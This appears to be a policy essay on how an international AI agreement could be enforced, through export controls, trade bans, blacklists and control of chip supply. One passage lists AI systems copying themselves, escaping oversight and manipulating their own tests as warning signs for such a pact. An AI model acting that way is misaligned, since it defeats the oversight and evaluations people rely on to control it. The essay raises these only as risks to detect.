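The closest precedent for denying a rival advanced technology is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it during the Cold War to coordinate their export controls, the legal limits on selling listed goods or knowledge abroad. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Officials met in Paris to agree on lists of banned items, including computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools.

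Members had to decide unanimously, so any of them could refuse the exception a government needed to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc. As with the Iran snapback, disagreement left the restriction in place. But a single ally could also stop the US from adding an item to the list. The US also had to share the power to grant exceptions, although by the 1970s it was asking for many of them itself.

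Washington therefore relied on pressure as well as votes. Under a 1951 law, countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American aid, which Western Europe needed at the time. It no longer needed that aid by 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Even Margaret Thatcher's government told British companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan dropped the measures within months.

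Companies also evaded CoCom's export restrictions. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with advanced milling equipment and controls. American analysts later found that Soviet submarines had quieter propellers. Both companies had broken their own countries' export rules, but CoCom had no power to punish them, and the US Congress imposed its own trade penalties.

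The controls probably slowed the Soviet Union without stopping it. In 1978 the Pentagon official in charge of them estimated that they had contributed to a two-to-five-year American lead in electronics. He was not a neutral judge, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet economy's inability to absorb new technology mattered more. China has been much better at using the technology it obtains. A two-year delay in AI might still be valuable if governments used it to make systems safer, but it would not enforce a permanent limit.

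CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 member countries, more than twice as many as CoCom had, but it has much less power over them. Members share information about sensitive exports, and each decides for itself what to sell. Russia is a member and has obstructed updates to the control lists.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

A group can also withhold the benefits of cooperation from outsiders. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro called this "outcasting" in a 2011 article of that name. They argued that law does not need a police force if a community can exclude those who break its rules. Medieval Iceland had laws and courts but no police. When a court declared a man an outlaw, others had to refuse him food and shelter. Hathaway and Shapiro see the same method in modern treaties, including the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals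 that damage the ozone layer.

Because the ozone layer is a public good, members of the Montreal Protocol could not stop outsiders from benefiting as it recovered, but they could restrict trade with them. The treaty banned imports of the main chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and an amendment banned exports to them from 1993. Members also stopped buying products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from non-parties. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it kept to the same limits as members.

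This made membership more attractive as more countries joined. Suppose that staying outside is worth 10 to a country, and that it would lose 25 if it were shut out of the whole world market. If members hold a share *m* of that market, an excluded country loses 25*m*, so it does better to join once *m* passes 0.4. If other outsiders can replace half of what it loses, its net loss is only 12.5*m* and the threshold rises to 0.8. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. In this example, a two-thirds share would be enough to make joining worthwhile unless other outsiders replaced half of the loss.

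Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, partly because of trade restrictions. Companies were also developing substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and the richer members paid poorer ones to switch. In 1990 they promised a larger fund if China and India joined, and both did within two years. When Russia fell behind in the mid-1990s, the members restricted its exports of the chemicals but also helped pay to close the factories that made them.

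The United States pushed hard for the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, and its environmental agency had estimated that cutting them would benefit the country even if no other country did the same. But the agreement needed Europe, which was also a major producer. Once it was in force, each member's customs officers applied the same trade rules without waiting for Washington. The main difference from AI is that no government thought these chemicals would decide who dominated the world.

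### Blacklists and Wagman's proposal

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 founded it in 1989, and it now has about 40 members, including China. Experts from other countries review each government's laws and how well it applies them. The FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they fix them. It can also call on all countries to take countermeasures against those on its much shorter blacklist, which has included Iran and North Korea.

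The grey list requires no sanctions, but it can be expensive for listed countries. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital flowing into emerging and developing economies by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Banks protect themselves by checking customers in listed countries more carefully, charging them more or dropping them. This eases the problem of second-order free riding because no government has to volunteer to punish. However, earlier research on tax havens found no consistent effect from blacklisting.

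The FATF decides by consensus, so powerful countries can keep their friends off its lists or let them be listed. In 2018 the US campaigned to put Pakistan on the grey list and succeeded after China and Saudi Arabia reportedly dropped their objections. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist it despite repeated Ukrainian requests. Much of the lists' effect also comes from foreign banks' need to do business in dollars.

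Wagman, who proposed a US-China AI pact in September 2026, used to chair the FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. The proposal focuses on catastrophes that neither government wants, such as AI systems that copy themselves, escape oversight or help someone carry out a biological attack. It leaves out privacy, censorship and military use, on which the two governments are unlikely to agree soon.

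The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs. These could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in the use of AI chips. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards were improving, developers would slow or pause specified work before reaching it. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than a permanent speed limit. Perfect verification is impossible, so the aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough, that complying is the rational choice.

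Agreeing on the triggers early is sensible because it leaves less to argue about in a crisis. However, some triggers are harder to see than others. Outsiders may notice a large new data centre, but normally only the developer would know if a model tried to cheat on its tests. Wagman notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, but that this would not by itself reassure a rival government.

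Making penalties strong enough to deter cheating is a harder problem. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has the most power over countries that need foreign banks more than those banks need them. Its reviewers found in 2016 that the United States did not meet the standard on identifying who really owns companies, yet the country never went on the FATF's grey list. In a pact between the United States and China, each would have to punish the only other country that is similarly powerful.

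### What an AI group would need to withhold

A group could not stop outsiders from benefiting from lower AI risk, so it would have to withhold something else, most obviously AI chips, rented computing power or access to the best models. Drezner cites trade theory suggesting that, for goods that are easy to replace, a country needs more than half of the world's productive capacity to worsen a target's terms of trade. Few countries have that share for any product, but a small group may have it together. The most advanced chips are also unusually hard to replace.

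The group would also have to act fast. In Early's data, targets without outside help were most likely to concede four to ten years after sanctions began, which would be far too late to stop a training run. The group would do better to require approval before each large shipment, as CoCom did, than to wait for a violation and then recruit partners. Advance approval would do little about chips a country already had or could make itself.

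The three groups relied on the United States to different degrees. CoCom depended on it most, for technology and for pressure on reluctant members. The FATF relies on the reach of the dollar, though its members review one another. The US helped create the Montreal Protocol, which then came closest to working without a leader. An AI group built around American technology would start out much like CoCom, and if the United States broke the agreement, the other members would have little to withhold from it.

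## How does the power to punish become lasting leverage?

A state that can cut others off from chips, banks or AI models to enforce an agreement can use the same threat to get other things it wants. This leverage usually builds gradually. Other countries come to depend on something the enforcer controls, and the enforcer learns a great deal about them. It decides who gets exemptions from its restrictions and starts asking for unrelated favours in return. Eventually companies and governments do what it wants without being threatened.

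### Dependence through trade

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described how such leverage begins. Any government can stop trade across its own borders, so a country that gains a lot from trading with another has a lot to lose if the other stops that trade. The leverage is greater if the dependent country would struggle to find other customers and suppliers.

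Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany bought 59% of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52% of its imports, but trade with Bulgaria made up less than 2% of Germany's total. Ending that trade would have been disastrous for Bulgaria but only a minor problem for Germany. Bulgarian exporters who depended on German orders also had reason to want good relations with Germany, so it could gain influence without making a threat.

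A country can also use trade to reduce its dependence, by buying from reliable partners and building up stocks. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the same aim today in efforts to make chips at home and stockpile rare earths. He adds that finance, which was in disarray in the 1930s, has since become a major way to apply economic pressure.

### Watching and blocking payments

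Hirschman mostly studied pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that a country has more leverage when a whole network runs through it. Networks tend to centralise because each new user makes the largest hub more useful to everyone else. A government with legal authority over the hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect", named after a prison design that let one guard observe every inmate) and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

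Their main case is SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared becoming dependent on a rival system owned by the bank now called Citibank. They put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid choosing between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016 it had some 11,000 users in more than 200 countries and carried 6.5 billion messages a year.

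In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force asked SWIFT for records that might help trace criminal money. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT could hardly resist, because it kept a copy in Virginia. It secretly supplied data until newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. European politicians objected, but most of their governments accepted the arrangement as long as the US shared what it found.

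The US and the EU then used SWIFT to punish Iran. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. The following month the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect the Iranian banks under EU sanctions. Iran made reconnection a priority in the nuclear talks and got it in the 2015 deal.

Farrell and Newman think the EU would probably not have agreed to the first cut-off of Iranian banks from SWIFT without American pressure, and that the US might have struggled to achieve it against united European opposition. In 2018, after the US had left the nuclear deal, the EU opposed a second cut-off, but SWIFT disconnected important Iranian banks anyway. Even when a small bloc formally shares control of a chokepoint, its strongest member can still decide how to use it.

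### Exemptions and what they cost

SWIFT carries the payment instructions, but the money moves between bank accounts. When two foreign banks settle a payment in dollars, it usually passes through accounts at banks in the United States. This process, called dollar clearing, brings the payment under American law. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

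Secondary sanctions go further, because they penalise third parties for dealing with a sanctioned state even if the deal has no American connection. When the US restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the French oil company Total was developing an Iranian gas field. The French government opposed the American policy, and the EU forbade European companies to comply with the sanctions. Total still pulled out after failing to get a waiver. It had explained that US banks took part in more than 90% of its financing.

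Washington also gained leverage from its ability to waive or lift sanctions. In November 2018 it allowed eight buyers of Iranian oil, including China, India and Turkey, to keep buying for six months, and then let the exemptions lapse. That year it also sanctioned the Russian metals group En+, whose president stepped down to help win relief. The Treasury lifted those sanctions in January 2019, after the group's owner, Oleg Deripaska, gave up majority control.

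These concessions at least concerned the reason for the sanctions, but in the case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, a penalty for evading sanctions became part of a trade negotiation. In April 2018 the US banned American companies from selling parts to ZTE because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. The ban forced ZTE to halt its main operations. The next month President Trump offered to reconsider and linked the offer to the trade deal he was negotiating with China. The US lifted the ban after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the US.

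### Access to AI chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration published its AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as a compromise between keeping control of advanced AI, promoting American products and gaining leverage over other governments. The rule capped the total processing performance of the chips a country could import. The table gives this as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

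| Group | Access to advanced US chips | How to get more |
|---|---|---|
| Close US allies | Almost unrestricted | Not needed |
| Most other countries | 50,000 H100-equivalents per country for 2025–27 | An agreement with the US could double the cap, and approved data centre companies could exceed it |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Sales already banned | No route offered |

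A data centre company that wanted to exceed the caps had to meet security standards and report regularly to the US, so its expansion would have given Washington information as well as influence. A government that wanted a higher cap had to adopt American standards for protecting the technology. These demands were at least related to the purpose of the controls, and every country could read them in advance. But the way countries were grouped was political. Israel and Poland were in the middle group, and the rule did not specify how a country could move up. The Carnegie Endowment recommended making promotion possible, partly to give other governments a stronger reason to make Washington an attractive offer.

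The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It replaced the rule with separate bargains with individual countries, which the political scientist Bauerle Danzman criticises in *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). The United Arab Emirates secured access to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, at least ten times what its basic cap would have allowed over three years. Saudi Arabia got a similar arrangement as part of a $600 billion investment package. South Korea, which had been in the most favoured group under the old rule, now faced conditions that included investing in American data centres. Commerce Department officials cited the Gulf deals as the model.

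There is a case for bargaining like this. Before the repeal, the Carnegie Endowment suggested using chips to get the Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries, which would have served the purpose of the controls. But it warned that American officials could not competently negotiate dozens of separate deals. They might give away an important technology for something like larger soybean purchases, or ask for too much and lose the market to China.

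Discretion also makes it harder to know what the government is being paid for. Around the time of the Emirati deal, an investment firm chaired by the UAE's national security adviser bought $2 billion of digital currency from World Liberty Financial. Its founders include Trump, three of his sons and Steve Witkoff, the envoy who had negotiated the chip deal. The timing doesn't prove that one transaction paid for the other, but a published rule with fixed conditions would have given less reason for suspicion.

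In August 2025 the US government began asking for money directly. It agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume sales of certain AI chips to China if they gave the Treasury 15% of the revenue. Trump had first asked for 20%. In December he approved sales of a more capable chip, Nvidia's H200, in return for 25% of the revenue. The following month the Commerce Department began reviewing such exports case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

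An enforcer that takes a share of sales loses income when it stops them. On $10 billion of sales, a 15% share is $1.5 billion and a 25% share is $2.5 billion. Neither is enough to stop the US from punishing a violation it considered dangerous. The damage to US credibility probably matters more. Washington had told other governments that these chips were too dangerous to sell to China, and then it sold permission to sell them. Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch or the Japanese should keep giving up Chinese customers for a policy the US itself was undermining.

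Companies have adapted to the new system. Nvidia spent nearly seven times as much lobbying the federal government in 2025 as in 2024. Bauerle Danzman argues that when officials decide case by case, companies have reason to move money from research to lobbying. Nvidia also had far more money and more at stake in 2025, so the new system may explain only part of the increase.

### The order to withdraw two AI models

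On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to finished AI models. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

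The government feared that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

Foreign users lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available throughout. American users initially lost both models too, but on 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic described these partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could also use the model, but foreign organisations had to wait for the controls to end.

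The direct harm abroad was modest, but the order showed how quickly access could disappear and how little the existing rules protected it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. When the department issued the order, Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to people from every foreign country. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

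Washington made no known demand of foreign governments in return for restoring access, so the restrictions were not yet leverage over them. The companies gave way instead. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with additional cybersecurity safeguards after talks with the government. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

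But foreign governments could see that the next order might come with a demand. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the episode a step towards the "practical normalisation of access cut-offs". A European Commission spokesman, quoted by The Decoder, said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological independence. Politicians as far apart as France's Gabriel Attal and the Netherlands' Geert Wilders made similar calls, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). These are statements of intent, and European governments had said much the same about the dollar in 2018.

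### How leverage wears out

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage "in a contained system". The advantage shrinks if others can leave the system.

Suppose a country that is cut off loses 20 in the first year and 4 less in each later year, as it finds substitutes. Its yearly losses are 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4, or 60 in all. A country already three years into substitution when the cut-off came would lose only 8 and then 4, or 12 in all.

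| Years of substitution before the cut-off | Total loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 |

Suppose that breaking an AI agreement would bring the country a gain of 10, and that the chance of being caught and punished is 0.72. An unprepared country complies because it expects to lose 43.2 if it cheats, while a country with three years of preparation expects to lose only about 8.6 and cheats. A government that planned to break the agreement would therefore look for other suppliers first, and inspectors might see nothing illegal in that.

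Even a government with no such plans may want to prepare for a cut-off. Three years of preparation would save it 48 if the cut-off came. If preparing costs 12, it is worthwhile once the chance of a cut-off exceeds one in four. Each time the enforcer uses its power in a dispute unrelated to AI, other governments have reason to raise their estimate of that chance. In March 2026, for example, Trump threatened to end all trade with Spain because it would not let the US use shared bases for strikes on Iran.

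The example assumes that a country can build substitutes as quickly before a cut-off as after it. In practice, domestic suppliers struggle to find customers while better imports are available. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a version of this argument when he urged Trump to let China depend on American chips. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then said on television that the US wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials responded by telling companies not to buy the chips in question, and within weeks a regulator had banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). China chose to accept some of the harm of a cut-off early so that a later one would do less damage. It had already begun to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips after the ZTE ban in 2018.

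Russia reacted similarly when Western politicians talked of cutting it off from SWIFT in 2014. Its central bank started building another messaging system, and President Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". After the EU disconnected major Russian banks in 2022, Russia moved most of its trade with China into roubles and yuan.

But financial leverage has weakened more slowly than such warnings suggested. In December 2023 the US threatened secondary sanctions on foreign banks that helped Russia's war industry, and many Chinese banks began delaying or refusing Russian payments. Britain, France and Germany set up a company in 2019 to trade with Iran without dollars, but it completed only one transaction before closing in 2023. The dollar's share of the world's official currency reserves has fallen from about 71% in 2000 to under 60%, but the dollar was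 still on one side of 89% of currency trades in April 2025.

The enforcer's rivals try hardest to escape its leverage, because they expect to be its targets. Allies have more trade to lose by leaving and less reason to fear punishment, so they mostly stay. Over time the enforcer may therefore keep its leverage over allies such as Belgium or Japan but lose it over the countries most likely to break an AI agreement. Farrell and Newman think the leverage would erode much faster if allies left too, because they are the ones with the means to build a rival hub.

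Leverage can also fail when the target still depends on the enforcer but no longer believes that obeying will bring relief. In his 2019 warning about nonproliferation sanctions, mentioned earlier, Nicholas Miller gives the example of the American agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years from 1994. North Korea broke the spirit of the deal by starting a secret enrichment programme, but only after the US had repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, including sanctions relief. The US then abandoned the agreement.

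Miller, writing for CNAS, also advises putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes, rather than withholding relief until a country changes its behaviour in many areas. The same advice applies to bargaining with AI chips. If a country stopped a forbidden training run but was still denied chips because of a tariff dispute, it would have little reason to stop the next one.

### Would power over AI last longer?

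An enforcer might keep advanced AI for itself while an agreement denied it to other countries. Its leverage could then last longer than leverage over payments, because the withheld technology would keep improving. In the example above, the yearly loss starts at 20, and substitutes reduce it by 4 each year. If progress in the withheld technology adds 2 a year, the loss falls by only 2 a year, lasts ten years and totals 110 instead of 60. If progress adds 4 a year, the loss stays at 20 a year indefinitely.

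The agreement itself would do even more to preserve the enforcer's position. Countries usually escape dependence by building substitutes. Russia could legally build its own payment system, and China can legally develop its own chips. But under an agreement that reserved advanced AI for the enforcer, building a substitute would be a violation that inspectors would be looking for and the enforcer would have the right to punish.

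A large enough lead might also become an economic one. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores this possibility and describes its own conclusions as tentative. Countries have historically grown at a roughly steady percentage rate, so two that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If AI systems and robots can do all kinds of work, however, a country can turn output into more workers, which produce more output. Its growth rate then rises with the size of its economy, and a larger economy pulls away from a smaller one. In Forethought's simple model, an economy that starts at size *Y₀* reaches this size after *t* years:

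*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)*

Here *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. With *k* at 0.01, a leader that starts twice as large as everyone else combined would move ahead as follows.

| Year | Leader | Everyone else | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

The formula gives an infinite economy in year 50, so only the direction of the change is informative. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed up growth much.

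Even if growth accelerates in this way, the leader must start with more than half of world output, because the other countries could otherwise trade among themselves and outgrow it. The US produces about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise in US output relative to other countries would take the US share to about 70%. The US and its allies already produce more than half, so a small bloc could meet the condition sooner than a single dominant country.

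No country makes everything it needs. If the US stopped trading, for example, it would have to recreate years of Dutch work on chipmaking machines. Forethought does not think this dependence settles whether a leading country could outgrow the rest. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep the same share of world output and could still go on to outgrow the others. It might even threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

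Copying is a more serious obstacle, because other countries can buy, steal or imitate technologies that the leader has to discover. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training methods. Customers who use an AI model over the internet can train their own models on its answers. Much of the world's factory equipment is also outside the US, so American companies would earn the most by using their AI to help foreign factories build better machines, which would leave those machines abroad. Secrets might be easier to keep once AI systems did most of the research, since fewer people would know how it worked. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

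That effort would reduce the enforcer's everyday leverage. A bank that joins SWIFT becomes more dependent without learning much about how to replace it. But if an AI enforcer sells other countries access to its best models, they have something to lose and also learn from what they use. If it keeps the models to itself, it protects its lead but has no access to threaten to withdraw. It could try selling older models and keeping the newest. Phenomenal World suggests that poorer countries could become locked in even if they only rent AI systems, because replacing software built into public services is expensive.

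Chips give weaker leverage than the dollar for another reason. Bauerle Danzman notes that the chip supply chain is much less hierarchical than the dollar system, so the US needs other countries' help to control it. Those countries may be less willing to help a country that intends to outgrow them too.

Members of a small bloc would have a similar worry about one another. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a group and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. The members might trust a common ideology to prevent this, or find a way to bind themselves with AI-enabled commitments. Without that assurance, some members would have reason to keep the excluded countries able to compete.

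The prospect of a permanent advantage for the enforcer would also make the original agreement harder to enforce. A state asked to give up advanced AI would gain more by cheating if the enforcer kept the technology than if the limit applied to everyone. If its gain rose from 10 to 50, the expected loss of 43.2 in the earlier example would no longer deter it.

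## Which states could stop an AI defector today?

Whether anyone could cut off a defector's chips before it finished a forbidden system depends mostly on which state defected. The United States could stop a large AI project almost by itself in a small country, and in most allied countries if it were willing. It could slow China but probably not stop it. A few countries could seriously hurt the US, but most of them depend on it for protection.

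### Who controls the supply of chips

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all the leading chips. It needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US, produce the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins memory and processor, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU*.

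China is strongest in materials. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). It also refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. Its own AI chips, mainly from Huawei, make up a small but growing share of world capacity.

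| Country | What it could withhold | How soon a defector would notice |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chips, rented computing power, closed AI models, design software, factory tools | At once for rented computing and models, at the next purchase for chips |
| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging | Within months, as stocks of finished chips ran out |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Within months |
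| Netherlands | Lithography machines and their maintenance | Years for new machines, sooner for maintenance |
| China | Rare earths, gallium, graphite, Huawei chips | Depends on the defector's stockpiles |

Cutting off supplies doesn't remove the chips a defector already has, so it also matters who owns the existing chips. The research group Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of that capacity is in data centres outside the United States.

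Estimates of China's share of AI computing power vary with the method. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by electrical power, which overstates the share of a country with less efficient chips. A later count of chips by owner, which Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI, attributes 1.12 million of 20.2 million to China, or under 6%. That count would miss the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. By every measure here, China is a distant second, and all other countries are further behind.

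### How American law reaches goods made abroad

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a chip bound for a data centre in Malaysia may never enter the United States. American export law can still cover it through the foreign direct product rule. This rule applies to specified foreign-made goods if certain American technology or software was used to make either the goods or important equipment in the factory that produced them. Nearly every advanced chip factory has such equipment. A company that ignores the rule risks fines and losing its American suppliers.

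The US used a version of the rule against Huawei in 2020. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei in May and stopped deliveries in September, although no Taiwanese law required it to.

American law can also cover a foreign product that contains American parts, though it normally exempts products in which those parts make up only a small share of the value. The US rule of November 2026 removes this exemption for AI chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone in the world who sells or transfers such chips needs a US licence if they know that the data centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already exceed this limit have 90 days to get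 a licence.

The US still needs allied governments wherever a company can't or won't act against its own government's wishes. Lithography is the clearest case. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld the licence since 2019. When the US restricted sales of other chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it needed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their companies too. The Dutch and Japanese rules took effect only in the second half of 2023, and Chinese chipmakers bought heavily in the meantime. In December 2024 the US extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted both countries, which had their own controls.

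Washington could have claimed authority over many of ASML's machines because they contain American parts. But if the Dutch government had told ASML to honour its contracts, as Thatcher told British companies to do over the Soviet pipeline, punishing ASML would have damaged the only supplier of machines that American chip companies depend on. Foreign governments also control who may enter a factory, seize a shipment or inspect a data centre on their territory.

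### A small state or an American ally

A small state would need thousands of advanced chips to train a system near the frontier, and almost all of them would fall under American law. The US could refuse to license the sale, stop cloud companies from renting computing power to the state, and blacklist any middlemen.

The US showed how little consent it needs for this when, in November 2026, it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, and blacklisted the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba (AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026)). These governments had broken no agreement. The US wanted to stop chips from being diverted to China. The requirement exempts sales to American companies' own operations in the five countries, so those companies can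 keep expanding there. Washington could order them to switch off a defector's access.

China is the obvious alternative supplier of chips, but it is short of computing power. It could equip a small project elsewhere, but supplying a very large one would mean taking chips from its own companies. A host government could also seize an American-owned data centre before its operator disabled it. Washington would then have to rely on financial sanctions or force.

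Most American allies depend on the US at least as much. Germany, Japan and France have only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters, according to Epoch AI. But the US would often be less willing to act against them, because it wants their bases, trade and diplomatic support.

Some partners could also retaliate. If the US cut off the Netherlands or South Korea, it would risk losing the lithography machines or memory that its AI industry needs. Taiwan, which the US supports without a formal alliance, has an even stronger position in chips. As with South Korea's nuclear programme in the 1970s, a limited threat, such as delaying the next batch of chips, would be more believable than a threat to end all technology trade.

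### China

In autumn 2025 the US and China each threatened the other's supplies, and then both backed down. On 29 September the US extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On 9 October China widened the rare earth controls it had introduced in April, claiming authority over some goods made abroad with even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the US does with its foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, both governments suspended their new controls for a year. China also suspended the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US that it had imposed in December 2024 in response to tighter American chip controls.

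The truce restrained Washington for about a year. The Trump administration held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). In *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength*, Burnham (2025) blames the same fear for Trump's approval that December of sales of the H200, which is less advanced than Nvidia's newest chips but better than Chinese ones. Burnham calls China a peer that can exert pressure without openly using its power. Fear is probably only part of the explanation for the sales, since Jensen Huang lobbied for them and the government gets a share of the revenue.

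Beijing was slow to accept the offer. The US approved about ten Chinese buyers, but in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that the number of chips shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). That month Chinese officials told leading AI companies that they could apply to buy a limited number if they explained why they needed the chips. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

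Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter ending 25 October. But in early November around 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong, because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without saying why (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

A government that turns away chips to protect its own chip industry would probably accept a much greater shortage for an AI system it thought decisive. But Beijing did let in some American chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) say it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Losing American chips would therefore still hurt China.

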